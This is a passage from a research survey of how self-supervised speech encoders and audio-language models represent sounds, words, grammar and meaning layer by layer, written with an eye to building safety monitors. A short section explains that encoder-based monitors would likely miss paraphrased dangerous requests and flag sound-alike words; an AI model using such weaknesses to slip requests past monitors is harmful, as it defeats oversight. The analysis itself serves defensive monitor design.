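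One possible reason is that wav2vec 2.0 is trained on a multiple-choice task, while HuBERT is trained to predict clusters. Another is that HuBERT's second round of training builds those clusters from hidden states instead of acoustic measurements.

Huo and Dunbar (2025) separated these two explanations in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*. They trained an ordinary HuBERT and a hybrid that used wav2vec 2.0's multiple-choice task, each for two rounds. The choice of task made little difference, but the number of rounds mattered a great deal. After one round, the correlation with word identity peaked at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7, then fell almost to its starting level by the top layer. After two rounds, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less. Correlation with phonemes dropped steeply above layer 9 only in the first-round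 models.

Second-round models have had more total training, which could explain the difference from first-round models. To check, Huo and Dunbar trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for 500,000 updates, as many as both rounds of HuBERT combined, and it still looked like a first-round model. A third round of HuBERT raised the word scores again. So the top layers seem to match the abstraction level of their prediction targets, staying close to sound if the targets are acoustic and becoming more abstract if the targets come from the middle of another network. This experiment covered only 12-layer models.

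He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, made a much smaller change to the targets. They used S-JEPA, a model that predicts a probability for each of 100 clusters. For each frame, they kept the most likely cluster's probability in place and shuffled the remaining probabilities among the other clusters. Speech sounds could be read more accurately from the model after training on the unshuffled targets, by 1.55, 0.12 and 1.07 percentage points in three runs. The effect is small, and nearly zero in one run, but it is in the same direction in all three.

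### Why "use layer 9" does not transfer

If the training targets shape what each layer encodes, a layer number that works for one encoder may be wrong for another. In *InsideSSL*, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) trained linear probes for phonemes on several 12-layer models. The probes did best at layers 7 and 8 of HuBERT and WavLM, but at layer 4 of data2vec, which learns to predict averaged hidden states from the top layers of a companion network.

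The sharpest contrast comes from a test that does arithmetic with speech sounds. [b] differs from [p] in the same way that [d] differs from [t]: the vocal folds vibrate. If a layer represents this difference as a consistent direction, then

$$r_{[b]} \approx r_{[d]} - r_{[t]} + r_{[p]},$$

where each $r$ is the hidden state for one sound. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, count an analogy as successful if the result is more similar to a real [b] than other sounds are, though less similar than another recording of [b]. On English sentences, 94 percent of analogies succeeded in the last layer of HuBERT Large and 92 percent in the last layer of WavLM Large. In wav2vec 2.0 the best result was 61 percent, in a middle layer. A plain spectrogram scored zero.

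The same shift occurs for words, but it is smaller. Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, looked for the layer that best distinguishes recordings of the same word from recordings of different words. The table lists their results beside the others and also gives each peak as a fraction of the number of transformer layers. The exact layers in the analogies row come from a follow-up study, *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026).

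| Model (transformer layers) | Property and test | Peak layer | Fraction of depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large (24) | Acoustics, CCA with spectrogram | Up to 2 | Up to 0.08 | Pasad and colleagues, 2021 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base (12) | Speech sounds, mutual information | 6–7 | 0.50–0.58 | Pasad and colleagues, 2021 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, 60,000 hours (24) | Speech sounds, mutual information | 11 and 18–19 | 0.46 and 0.75–0.79 | Pasad and colleagues, 2021 |
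| wav2vec 2.0 Large, 60,000 hours (24) | Word identity, mutual information | 12–18 | 0.50–0.75 | Pasad and colleagues, 2021 |
| HuBERT, first round (12) | Word identity, CCA | 6–7 | 0.50–0.58 | Huo and Dunbar |
| HuBERT, second round (12) | Word identity, CCA | 9 | 0.75 | Huo and Dunbar |
| HuBERT Base, WavLM Base (12) | Phonemes, linear probe | 7–8 | 0.58–0.67 | Sadok and Alameda-Pineda |
| data2vec Base (12) | Phonemes, linear probe | 4 | 0.33 | Sadok and Alameda-Pineda |
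| wav2vec 2.0 Large (24) | Speech sounds, analogies | 9 | 0.38 | Choi and colleagues |
| HuBERT Large, WavLM Large (24) | Speech sounds, analogies | 24 | 1.00 | Choi and colleagues |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base (12) | Same word or different | 8 | 0.67 | Pasad and colleagues, 2023 |
| HuBERT Base (12) | Same word or different | 9 | 0.75 | Pasad and colleagues, 2023 |
| WavLM Base (12) | Same word or different | 10 | 0.83 | Pasad and colleagues, 2023 |
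| WavLM Large (24) | Same word or different | 20 | 0.83 | Pasad and colleagues, 2023 |

Expressing layer positions as fractions of model depth doesn't give a general rule. HuBERT's peak for speech sounds is about 60 percent of the way up in one row and at the very top in another. The two rows differ in model size, training data and test, so it's hard to say which caused the difference.

The choice of test alone can change the best layer considerably. For speech sounds in wav2vec 2.0 Large, the best layer is 9, 11 or 18 to 19, depending on the method. The 2021 comparison with text-based word vectors peaked at layers 14 to 16, but when Pasad and colleagues used separate vectors for pronunciation, part of speech and broad categories of meaning, the peaks were at layers 8 to 11. Averaging over all speech sounds can also hide differences between them. Choi and colleagues found that vowels in WavLM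 Large have an early peak within the first ten layers. In recordings from 95 other languages, consonants have theirs between layers 10 and 20, perhaps because the cues to a consonant spread into neighbouring sounds. Results for both are still best at the final layer.

Studies disagree about which layers hold speaker identity. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda found that speaker identity and pitch were most readable in the early layers and faded towards the top, including in wav2vec 2.0. But Huo and Dunbar found that correlation with the speaker was highest near the top in their first-round models and in their wav2vec 2.0. They averaged each recording into a single vector, which may favour information repeated in every frame.

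A good score doesn't guarantee that a layer is usable. Layers 22 and 24 of wav2vec 2.0 Large have a correlation of about 0.6 with speech sounds, but the speech recognisers that Pasad and colleagues trained on them failed to converge. Still, across ten combinations of model and task, a layer's correlation with word identity predicted its rank on the task well (an average rank correlation of 0.90). The best single layer was never one of the model's last two.

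Someone building a monitor should therefore compare layers on the encoder they plan to use, with a test that resembles the monitor's job. They should also expect to train a new probe for each layer. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda trained decoders to turn one layer's hidden states back into speech, then fed them hidden states from other layers. In wav2vec 2.0 Base, the spoken content mostly survived swaps among layers 1 to 10 but broke down at layer 11. Decoders trained on low layers did particularly badly on high ones.

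### Phonetic detail or phonemes?

Most of the speech-sound labels above come from software that aligns a transcript with the recording using dictionary pronunciations. These labels record which sounds a word should contain, not exactly how the speaker pronounced it, so they can't show whether a layer encodes phonetic detail or the more abstract phoneme.

Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, found a way to separate phonemes from phonetic detail. English speakers release a puff of air after the "p" in "peak" but not after the "p" in "speak", which sounds much like the "b" in "beak". A probe for phonemes has to group "speak" with "peak", while a probe for phonetic detail has to group "speak" with "beak". Since either probe could succeed just by detecting the "s", the researchers added a third category of other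 sounds that follow an "s". They used recordings of single words and made-up words, all from one speaker.

In HuBERT Base, both the phoneme grouping and phonetic detail could be read almost perfectly before the first transformer layer. When each hidden state was reduced to its 16 main components to avoid this ceiling, the phoneme grouping was easier to read than phonetic detail in the late convolutional and early transformer layers, but the gap narrowed further up. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the network worked from detail to category.

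However, networks with random weights and networks trained only on non-speech sounds also did better on phonemes. These networks could hardly have learned English phonology, so the recordings may make that grouping easier. Martin and colleagues suggest that the speaker's pronunciation may be responsible. The study is good evidence that both kinds of information can be read from very early layers, but not that phonemes come first.

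Speakers of African American English often drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes". Speakers of other varieties of English do this too, but in different patterns. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined 6,760 such clusters from natural speech, about half of them reduced. Its probes distinguished reduced clusters from full ones about 70 to 80 percent of the time. In wav2vec 2.0 Base, accuracy peaked at layer 5 and rose again around layer 9. In Whisper-small, it rose and then levelled off.

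Mojarad and Tang then tested whether the models retain the missing consonant. They took words ending in "nt" or "nd" whose speakers had dropped the last sound, and trained a probe on the hidden states over the "n" alone to predict whether the missing consonant was "t" or "d". On fully pronounced words from new speakers, this probe reached about 93.5 percent in wav2vec 2.0 and 95 percent in Whisper, both at layer 9 of 12. They conclude that the models encode the reduced form as a systematic variant of the full one.

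A simpler explanation is that the probe recognised the word, since anything that identifies "want" also reveals that it ends in "t". The researchers kept the test speakers out of training but don't describe doing the same for words, and a single word could contribute up to 100 examples. Layer 9 is also close to where words are most readable in wav2vec 2.0. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels, and accuracy fell to between 46 and 53 percent. That is evidence against leakage, but it doesn't test for word recognition, because shuffling also breaks the link between a word and its label. Testing on words that never appeared in training would show whether the probe relies on recognising words.

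A speech encoder can still represent a word when the speaker drops a consonant. Mojarad and Tang cite studies in which commercial speech recognisers made up to twice as many errors for speakers of African American English. A probe might have been able to read some of the misrecognised words from a middle layer, but a monitor that relies on the transcript would repeat the errors.

### Where within a word to read

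Some frames of a spoken word are more informative than others. Pasad and colleagues found that, across ten models, a single frame from the centre of a word correlated with the word's identity as strongly as the average of all its frames. The second and third quarters of the word did equally well. In wav2vec 2.0 Base and HuBERT Base, the second quarter alone distinguished words better than the whole word did. The best place to read "heating" would therefore be around its middle, before the speaker has finished saying it. This works only because attention in these encoders runs in both directions, so a frame can draw on the audio that follows it.

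Individual frames also contain information about neighbouring sounds. Choi and colleagues found that their analogies, applied to the central frame of a speech sound, also worked for the sounds just before and after it, but hardly at all for sounds two places away. The directions for the previous, current and next sound are close to perpendicular, so the network can represent "this sound is voiced" and "the previous sound was voiced" in one frame without mixing them up.

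Averaging a word's frames can make a speech model seem to hold less information about words than it does. Pasad and colleagues found that models scored similarly on correlation with word identity, but differed widely when the researchers averaged each word's frames and compared the averages by cosine similarity. The wav2vec 2.0 model did poorly on that test, even though it held the information. The gap between models narrowed when the researchers compared words frame by frame, and narrowed again when they used a small trained network that read the frames in order.

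### When this structure appears in training

de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch: two each of wav2vec 2.0, first-round HuBERT and second-round HuBERT. They examined a saved copy of each model every 1,000 steps up to step 100,000. For categories such as speech sounds and word forms, they measured how tightly the members of a category cluster together compared with members of other categories. As a baseline they used a wav2vec 2.0 trained on non-speech recordings, and all the test speech came from one speaker.

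Scores for acoustics rose steeply in the first 10,000 training steps and then levelled off. At around the same point, the models began to outperform the non-speech baseline on speech sounds, syllables and words. Grammar came last. In wav2vec 2.0, scores passed the baseline at about 25,000 steps for parts of speech and about 50,000 for the links between words in a sentence. The layers specialised between 10,000 and 50,000 steps, and their roles changed little after that. Another 100,000 steps barely improved most scores, but those for the links between words kept rising.

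At the end of training, wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT showed the familiar sequence, with acoustics, speech sounds and syllables peaking in turn. Most information about words and grammar was concentrated in layer 7 of 12. In second-round HuBERT, however, speech sounds, syllables and word forms remained readable into the final layers, while measures of meaning and grammar peaked in earlier layers. The second-round model also learned these levels closer to simultaneously. This fits Huo and Dunbar's finding that the prediction targets matter most, and it means a higher layer is not always more abstract.

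A speech encoder can represent grammar better than the layer that supplied its training targets. Second-round HuBERT learned from clusters of hidden states at layer 6 of the first-round model, where grammar was no more readable than in the non-speech baseline. It still achieved better grammar scores than the first-round model had at any layer.

Other kinds of network learn in a similar order. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which networks learned phonemes, words and what words refer to in the same order whether they trained on sound alone or on sound with pictures. None of this proves that a model must learn words before it can learn grammar. de Heer Kloots and colleagues propose testing this directly by suppressing information about word forms throughout training and seeing whether grammar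 still emerges.

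## Do speech encoders represent meaning or only the sound of words?

Some researchers find word meaning in the middle layers of self-supervised speech models, while others find that sound dominates at every layer. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measure meaning. Pasad and colleagues, for example, compared the layers of wav2vec 2.0 with text-based vectors of word meaning and found the closest match in the middle layers. But each word has only one fixed vector, so a regression can predict the vector for "heating" even from a layer that distinguishes the word purely by its sound. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, point out that this problem affects any property that follows from a word's identity.

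### Near-homophones and synonyms

One way to test whether a model represents sound or meaning is to compare pairs of words that are similar in only one of the two. "Dig" sounds almost like "dog" but means something else, while "puppy" means nearly the same as "dog" but sounds nothing like it. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad et al., 2024) used both kinds of pair to test six self-supervised models, including versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM.

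They took synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. To find near-homophones, they wrote each word as a string of phonemes and counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into the other:

$$d(a,b) = \frac{\text{edits}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}.$$

"Heating" has five phonemes and loses one to become "eating", so their distance is 1/5, or 0.2. Pairs at 0.4 or below counted as near-homophones. Only about one in a thousand random word pairs is that close.

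The researchers sampled 10,000 spoken words from audiobook recordings and repeated the experiment five times. They cut each word out of its sentence, ran it through the model on its own, averaged its frames and measured the cosine similarity within each pair. Hidden states tend to point in similar directions regardless of the word, so the researchers subtracted the average similarity of random pairs.

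At every layer of every model, near-homophones were more similar than synonyms. Synonyms were still somewhat more similar than random pairs. Similarity for near-homophones and synonyms rose and fell together across layers, so no layer specialised in meaning. Choi and colleagues got nearly the same result when they compared words from one speaker at a time, which rules out differences between voices as the cause.

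Choi and colleagues also paired English words with words from six other languages. Synonyms were again more similar than random pairs, even in WavLM Large, which learned only from English speech. They suggest that the models may have a limited ability to translate. But shared sounds could explain some of this similarity, since "hotel" is nearly the same word in English, Polish and Indonesian, and they don't describe removing synonyms that sound alike.

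Other parts of the design probably make the models look worse at representing meaning than they are. WordNet treats words as synonyms if they share even one sense, such as "take" and "study", which can both mean learning a subject. The models also receive each word without its sentence, so they have no context for choosing between senses.

Huo and Dunbar have a more basic objection, which is that cosine similarity weighs all of a vector's directions together. In an invented example, meaning accounts for 5 percent of each vector's squared length and sound for the other 95 percent. Synonyms match fully in meaning and not at all in sound, while near-homophones match 80 percent in sound and not at all in meaning:

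$$\cos_{\text{syn}} = 0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0 = 0.05, \qquad \cos_{\text{hom}} = 0.05 \times 0 + 0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76.$$

A probe using only the 5 percent would still identify every pair of synonyms. The study is therefore good evidence that distances between hidden states mostly reflect sound, but not that meaning can't be read from those states. Choi and colleagues make a similar distinction. Distances matter most for discrete speech tokens, because these are produced by clustering nearby hidden states.

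### What intent tests measure

Speech models do very well on tests that seem to require meaning. In Fluent Speech Commands, a collection of 30,000 recordings, the model has to sort spoken commands into 31 intents, such as changing the language. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier on a frozen speech model, whose weights stay fixed, got more than 99 percent right.

One experiment tested whether the task needs meaning at all by replacing each command with counts of the words it contained and training a decision tree on them. The tree classifies a command through a series of checks, such as whether "heating" occurs and whether "off" occurs. The counts don't indicate that "heating" has anything to do with radiators, but the tree scored 100 percent on the original test set and on one with new speakers. On that collection and a smaller one, Snips Smartlights (1,660 recordings,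 six intents), it almost always matched or beat a single trained layer on top of a frozen speech model. The comparison included test sets that share as few phrases as possible with the training data.

The tree's better result shows that a high score on these tests is no evidence that a model represents meaning, because a model can earn one by recognising words and learning from the training labels which words go with which intent. The speech models may still represent meaning, since they could have scored lower because they had to recognise the words, while the tree was given them.

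A harder test would include pairs such as "turn off the heating and leave the lights on" and "turn off the lights and leave the heating on". The word counts are identical, so the tree could do no better than chance. It would also include requests that share no important words with the training examples, such as "shut the radiators down".

A later study, *From Sound to Sense* (2026), tests separately for words and meaning in spoken queries about satellite images. It uses one probe to identify which frequent words occur in a query and others to identify what the query refers to. It compares the probes for reference with probes on untrained versions of the layers above the speech encoder.

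### Whether the models treat words as units

Even recognising words could come down to recognising a few neighbouring sounds. Huo and Dunbar tested this on the 12-layer versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 by removing the sounds and checking whether the words remained. They labelled each frame with the phoneme spoken at that moment, fitted a regression that predicts the hidden state from the label, and subtracted the prediction:

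$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t - \hat{h}(p_t).$$

Here $p_t$ is the phoneme and $\hat{h}(p_t)$ is roughly the average hidden state for that phoneme. They repeated this with pairs and triples of neighbouring phonemes. This is a sensible precaution because a single frame also encodes the sounds on either side (Choi et al., 2026). They then tested whether a linear probe could identify the right word, out of 8,217, from a single frame.

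Before any subtraction, the probe was right a little over 90 percent of the time at its best layers, which were 9 and 10 in HuBERT and 7 and 8 in wav2vec 2.0. Subtracting single phonemes left the overall pattern unchanged. Subtracting phoneme triples lowered accuracy substantially for words of three to six phonemes, even at those layers, but it stayed well above the 50.3 percent from guessing the most common word for each triple. The best layers therefore seem to encode more about a word than the three sounds nearest the frame.

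The removal was incomplete. At layer 9 of HuBERT, a probe's accuracy at identifying phonemes fell from 86 percent to 28 percent, still above the 11.6 percent achieved by always guessing the most common phoneme. Huo and Dunbar also don't describe keeping frames from the same spoken word together when they split the data for training and testing. If neighbouring frames ended up on both sides, the probe could have relied partly on recognising individual recordings, which would inflate the scores for rare words most.

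Huo and Dunbar conclude that the models seem to treat words as units, but not that the models encode what the words mean. A layer could represent "heating" as a single unit without relating it to warmth. It is also possible that the models simply combine sounds over a stretch longer than three phonemes.

True homophones such as "wait" and "weight" would make a stricter test because they have the same phonemes. De Heer Kloots and colleagues describe a minimal-pair test of this kind. But *Letters hide the truth from our eyes* (2026) found measurable differences between the spectrograms of English pairs like these, so a model could pass by detecting those differences instead of the meaning.

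### Grammar is easier to read than concepts

A word's meaning also limits which sentences it makes sense in. In *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this to test 16 models on 116,300 pairs of synthetic sentences. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one that differ by one word or word ending. They averaged each sentence's hidden states at every layer and trained a linear probe to label the sentence as acceptable or unacceptable.

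| Level | Example pair (acceptable / unacceptable) | Self-supervised models, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Mark figured out *that* / *who* most governments appreciate Steve | Over 90% |
| Syntax and meaning together | Even Suzanne has *really* / *ever* joked around | Over 90% |
| Word endings | The *hospital* / *hospitals* appreciates Claire | 80–90% |
| Concepts | A *kettle* / *hammer* is used for boiling | About 60% |

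The probes found very little information about concepts such as kettles and hammers, scoring close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Speech recognisers and the encoders of audio-language models also scored lowest on concepts. The self-supervised models matched or beat the speech recognisers at every level, although they had never trained on text. The self-supervised models' scores fell in the last few layers, while those of Whisper and the Qwen audio encoders held steady or kept rising. EnCodec, a network built only to compress audio, stayed at chance.

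The gap between grammar and concepts is probably smaller than it looks. Networks with random weights also beat chance on syntax, but not on concepts, so some of the grammar score must come from the sound of the recordings. He and colleagues correct for this with a second score:

$$S = A_{\text{trained}}\left(1 + \frac{0.5 - A_{\text{untrained}}}{0.5}\right).$$

Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a trained model scores 92 percent on syntax and 62 percent on concepts, while its untrained version scores 60 and 50 percent. Correcting for the untrained scores gives about 0.74 for syntax and 0.62 for concepts, which shrinks the gap from 30 points to 12.

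Word identity may be a problem here as well. He and colleagues argue that minimal pairs rule out superficial cues because the two sentences share nearly all their words, but the probe judges one sentence at a time. If "ever" usually appears in the unacceptable sentences of a task, a probe trained on that task can do well just by detecting "ever". This wouldn't work for a concept like "hammer", because whether the word is right depends on the rest of the sentence, such as whether it describes driving in nails. The concept test may therefore be the only one of the four that reliably requires more than spotting a word, although it also requires some knowledge of the world. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues found that text models also do worse on concepts than on grammar.

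He and colleagues also probed individual moments and found that, in the self-supervised models, syntax was most readable 500 to 600 milliseconds before the word that decides whether the sentence is acceptable. As they acknowledge, this doesn't show that the encoders predict the word, because the encoders process the whole recording at once. A monitor on a live audio stream couldn't count on having the same information that early.

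### What "semantic" speech tokens contain

Developers often call tokens made from self-supervised models "semantic", to distinguish them from the "acoustic" tokens of an audio codec, a network that compresses and reconstructs sound. Mimi, the codec in the dialogue model Moshi, combines the two. It represents every 80 milliseconds of sound with eight tokens, each chosen from a different codebook, or numbered list of vectors. Moshi's developers trained the first codebook to imitate WavLM, a self-supervised model, and call it semantic. The other seven fill in the remaining detail.

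Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives*, repeated the comparison of synonyms and near-homophones on Mimi and three other codecs. In all four, near-homophones were closer to each other than synonyms were. In EnCodec and DAC, which only learn to reconstruct sound, beyond the first codebooks synonyms were often no closer than random pairs. The fourth codec, MiMo, also trains on speech recognition with a language model, and it too preserved far more phonetic information than meaning.

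The researchers then checked whether the codecs reflect how people produce speech. They used MRI films of people talking to measure the width of the airway at 120 points between the lips and the larynx, and correlated these widths with the codecs' features. Imitating WavLM had added a lot of phonetic information to Mimi's first codebook. This confirms that the "semantic" codebook encodes sound, but doesn't rule out that it also encodes meaning.

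The last test compared the vectors for spoken words with the vectors for the same words in text, before the language model processes either. The similarity measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the two sets of vectors arrange the words in a more similar way. Mimi scored 0.329 and MiMo 0.122, only 0.087 and 0.054 above the scores for randomly matched words. The language model therefore receives speech in a form quite unlike text, though its own layers might still make the two more similar.

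Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, looked at Mimi's first codebook in more detail, using two sentences read by 58 and 55 speakers. Their main measure is the share of uncertainty about the phoneme that disappears once the token is known:

$$\text{PNMI} = \frac{I(\text{phoneme};\text{token})}{H(\text{phoneme})}.$$

The score on the first sentence was 0.84, which was 3.8 times the score for random tokens. The typical token belonged to one phoneme about 89 percent of the time, but each phoneme had about six competing tokens.

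These numbers are consistent with a codebook of speech sounds, but they don't rule out a codebook of words. Everyone read the same sentences, so a token that identified a particular word would also predict its phonemes. For several phonemes, including /s/ and /g/, the tokens were almost entirely different between the two sentences. Saloev and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to neighbouring sounds, which is plausible, but two sentences aren't enough to separate the effect of neighbouring sounds from that of whole words.

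The terminology for "semantic" tokens is starting to change. *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* (2026) calls them "phonetic tokens". The older name could mislead a safety team, because a filter on these tokens would mostly respond to pronunciation rather than meaning.

### Training on transcripts or translations

Training to transcribe could push an encoder towards meaning, because knowing what a speaker is likely to say helps when the audio is unclear. Glazer and colleagues found a bias towards expected words in Whisper's encoder, using their "white lice" sentences, in which the speaker says an unexpected word. Qwen2-Audio had an even stronger bias, and transcribed the expected word instead of the spoken one in 251 of the 700 sentences. Patching activations from white noise into its encoder restored the spoken word in 171 of those 251.

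Glazer and colleagues conclude that meaning already influences the encoder. But an encoder could learn to predict "rice" after "white" just from how often the two words occur together, without representing that rice is food.

The same researchers also tested word meaning directly, using synthetic recordings of words from 11 categories, such as fruits, tools and countries. They trained linear probes on Whisper's encoder to tell pairs of categories apart. Some pairs became fairly easy to separate at layers 18 to 21, and average accuracy was highest in the last layer, at 85.6 percent.

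It's hard to know how much of this accuracy reflects meaning rather than sound. Many country names end in "-ia" or "-land", and many professions end in "-er" or "-ist", so a probe could sort them by sound. Countries were the easiest category, averaging 91.2 percent, while clothing words, which have no common ending, averaged 72.6 percent. Each category had only 50 words, and scores such as 96.7 and 93.3 percent suggest about 30 test words per pair. Glazer and colleagues describe no control for the form of the words. A good control would be to train a classifier on the phonemes alone and see whether Whisper's hidden states do any better.

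*From Words to Waves* (Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues, 2025) sorts a layer's word vectors into 600 clusters instead of choosing categories for a probe. It then checks whether at least 90 percent of the words in a cluster share a label, such as a part of speech or a category of meaning. In BERT, many clusters match such labels from the first layers. In HuBERT and in the speech encoders of two models trained on both speech and text, matches appear in the middle layers, peak in higher layers and remain less common than in BERT. Training on text as well as speech therefore didn't close the gap with BERT.

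One cluster in BERT contains nationalities and ethnic groups. One in HuBERT contains names that begin with the "j" sound of "John", and another contains names that end in "-ton". The HuBERT clusters group words by both sound and kind, which may be why both sides of the dispute can find support in the same layer.

Ersoy and colleagues also compared versions of BERT and HuBERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using speech synthesised from the written reviews for HuBERT. The two did almost equally well on positive reviews, with 95.0 and 93.3 percent, but on negative ones BERT got 93.2 percent and HuBERT 87.5. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that spoken sentiment depends more on intonation, which is harder to learn. But the speech was synthetic, so its intonation probably added little. HuBERT may simply have had more trouble with words such as "not", whose effect depends on the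 rest of the sentence. Either way, a speech encoder trained for a task about meaning can come close to a text model.

Translation gives the clearest evidence of meaning in an encoder, since a translator can't just write down the sounds it receives. In *Wave to Interlingua*, Abdullah, Shaik and Klakow (2024) studied XLS-R, a 24-layer multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, before and after training it to translate speech from 21 languages into English text. They took a spoken sentence in one language, such as German, and searched recordings in another, such as French, for the one a layer represented most similarly. The layer succeeded if that recording was a translation of the sentence. They did not train a probe, which could have learned the answer from labels.

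The original XLS-R did very badly at every layer. The translation-trained version was no better up to layer 8, but did better from layer 9 onwards. Its best results came after the last layer, in the adapter that shortens the sequence before the decoder writes the English text. *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* also found that shortening the sequence is crucial for bringing speech and text closer.

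Shared vocabulary probably helps with this task. Matching worked better between related languages, such as Catalan and French, than between Russian and French, and names sound similar in almost every language. But the original model received the same recordings and still failed, so similar sounds can't fully explain the result. A linear probe on the last layer's hidden states could still identify the language 88.6 percent of the time. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the encoder contains a shared space for meaning alongside information about the language.

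### What a monitor on the encoder alone could detect

A monitor on a self-supervised encoder or on Whisper's encoder could probably detect particular words and fixed phrases. But the same results suggest that it would raise false alarms at words that sound similar and miss paraphrases. For example, a probe trained on requests that contain "bomb" might flag "balm" and miss "explosive device". Adding both kinds of example to the training data should help, though it would only cover the wordings somebody thought of.

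A developer can check for this before relying on such a monitor. The test set should contain dangerous requests in wordings absent from training, and harmless sentences that sound like dangerous ones. The developer should also compare the monitor with a simple word counter run on correct transcripts. If the two perform equally well, the monitor may be detecting words rather than requests. None of the experiments above tested whether a frozen encoder separates "turn off the heating" from "don't turn off the heating" in new wordings, so a developer would have to test that too.

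Whisper's bias towards likely words could also mislead a monitor. If the encoder's representation already shifts towards "rice" when someone says "lice", a probe on its upper layers may detect the likely word instead of the spoken one. This would matter most for unusual requests, which safety monitors are often meant to catch.

An encoder trained for translation is a better candidate for recognising the same request in different words or even different languages. But Abdullah and colleagues matched whole sentences with their translations and didn't test paraphrases or dangerous requests.

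A separate speech encoder processes only the recording, without the developer's instructions or the earlier conversation, and better training can't supply that missing context. If a user says "now do the same with the other one", the encoder may represent every word correctly, but nothing in the audio shows what "the same" and "the other one" refer to. A monitor for requests like this has to read from a part of the system that also receives the earlier conversation.

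## Where do audio-language models turn speech into text-like content?

The language model inside most audio-language models was first trained on text alone. Because it already handles written words well, the easiest way for it to learn to process speech may be to convert the sound into something close to a transcript. The layer where this happens matters for monitoring because developers might be able to reuse tools built for text in the layers above it.

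Researchers have looked for text-like content by training probes to recover the letters in what a speaker said, checking whether hidden states for speech resemble those for written words, and testing whether the model answers as if it had received a transcript. The same model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Does the model behave like a cascade?

Billa starts from the information a task requires. Let $A$ be the audio, $T$ its transcript and $Y$ the correct answer. He defines the acoustic surplus of a task as

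$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Because a speech recogniser computes the transcript from the audio, the surplus equals $I(A;Y \mid T)$, which is what the audio still reveals about the answer to someone who has the transcript. It is close to zero for the topic of a news story and larger for sarcasm. Billa's cascade equivalence hypothesis is that when the surplus is near zero, an audio-language model will give the same answers as a cascade with the same language model, including the same wrong ones.

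This does not strictly follow, though he presents it as a necessary consequence. A surplus of zero means only that the sound adds nothing useful. A model could still make mistakes because of an accent that has no bearing on the answer, so the hypothesis has to be tested.

To test it, Billa paired Whisper with the language model inside each audio-language model. He calls this matched-backbone testing. Without it, two systems might disagree just because their language models reason differently. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

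$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two systems give the same answer and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. With four equally common news topics, chance agreement is 25 percent, so two systems that agree 95 percent of the time score 0.93.

Ultravox and its matched cascade scored exactly that on news topics, 0.78 on commonsense questions, and 0.75 on whether a film review was positive. Two cascades that differed only in the size of Whisper scored 0.93 to 0.98. Ultravox is therefore close to a cascade on topics and less close on the other two tasks. Its score on commonsense questions fell to 0.65 against a cascade with a different language model, so an unmatched comparison would have exaggerated the difference.

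When Ultravox and its matched cascade both got a topic wrong, they gave the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. The transcription was correct in 81 percent of these shared errors, so those errors came from the language model.

Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with scores from 0.54 to 0.85, and Billa concludes that it processes speech differently. But the two systems may use different language models. Billa reads Qwen2-Audio's hidden states up to layer 31, whereas Qwen2-7B, the model he pairs it with, has only 28 layers. Qwen2-Audio may be built on an earlier Qwen model, in which case some of the disagreement would come from the language models rather than from how they handle speech.

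Billa also added a babble of voices to the recordings. When the babble was as loud as the speaker, a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points, depending on the task. The audio-language models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade on sentiment to 5.6 points behind.

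Billa attributes the cascade's advantage on noisy speech to Whisper's training on a huge range of recordings. That can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2-Audio uses Whisper's encoder too. The cascade also keeps Whisper's decoder, which may help by turning the noisy sound into a plausible sentence before the language model receives anything. The test used only two synthetic voices.

### Text emerging layer by layer

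To see where a transcript might form, Billa read the hidden states of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio with two tools. The first, a probe that assigns a letter or a blank to each vector, is scored by the share of letters it recovers. The second, the logit lens, is scored by the share of decoded tokens that occur in the transcript.

| Layer | Ultravox, probe | Ultravox, lens | Qwen2-Audio, probe | Qwen2-Audio, lens |
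|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.0% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 0% | 0.1% | 49% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 7% | 1.2% | 51% | 1.3% |
| 20 | – | 7.6% | – | 4.2% |
| 24 | 11% | 14.9% | 43% | 13.5% |
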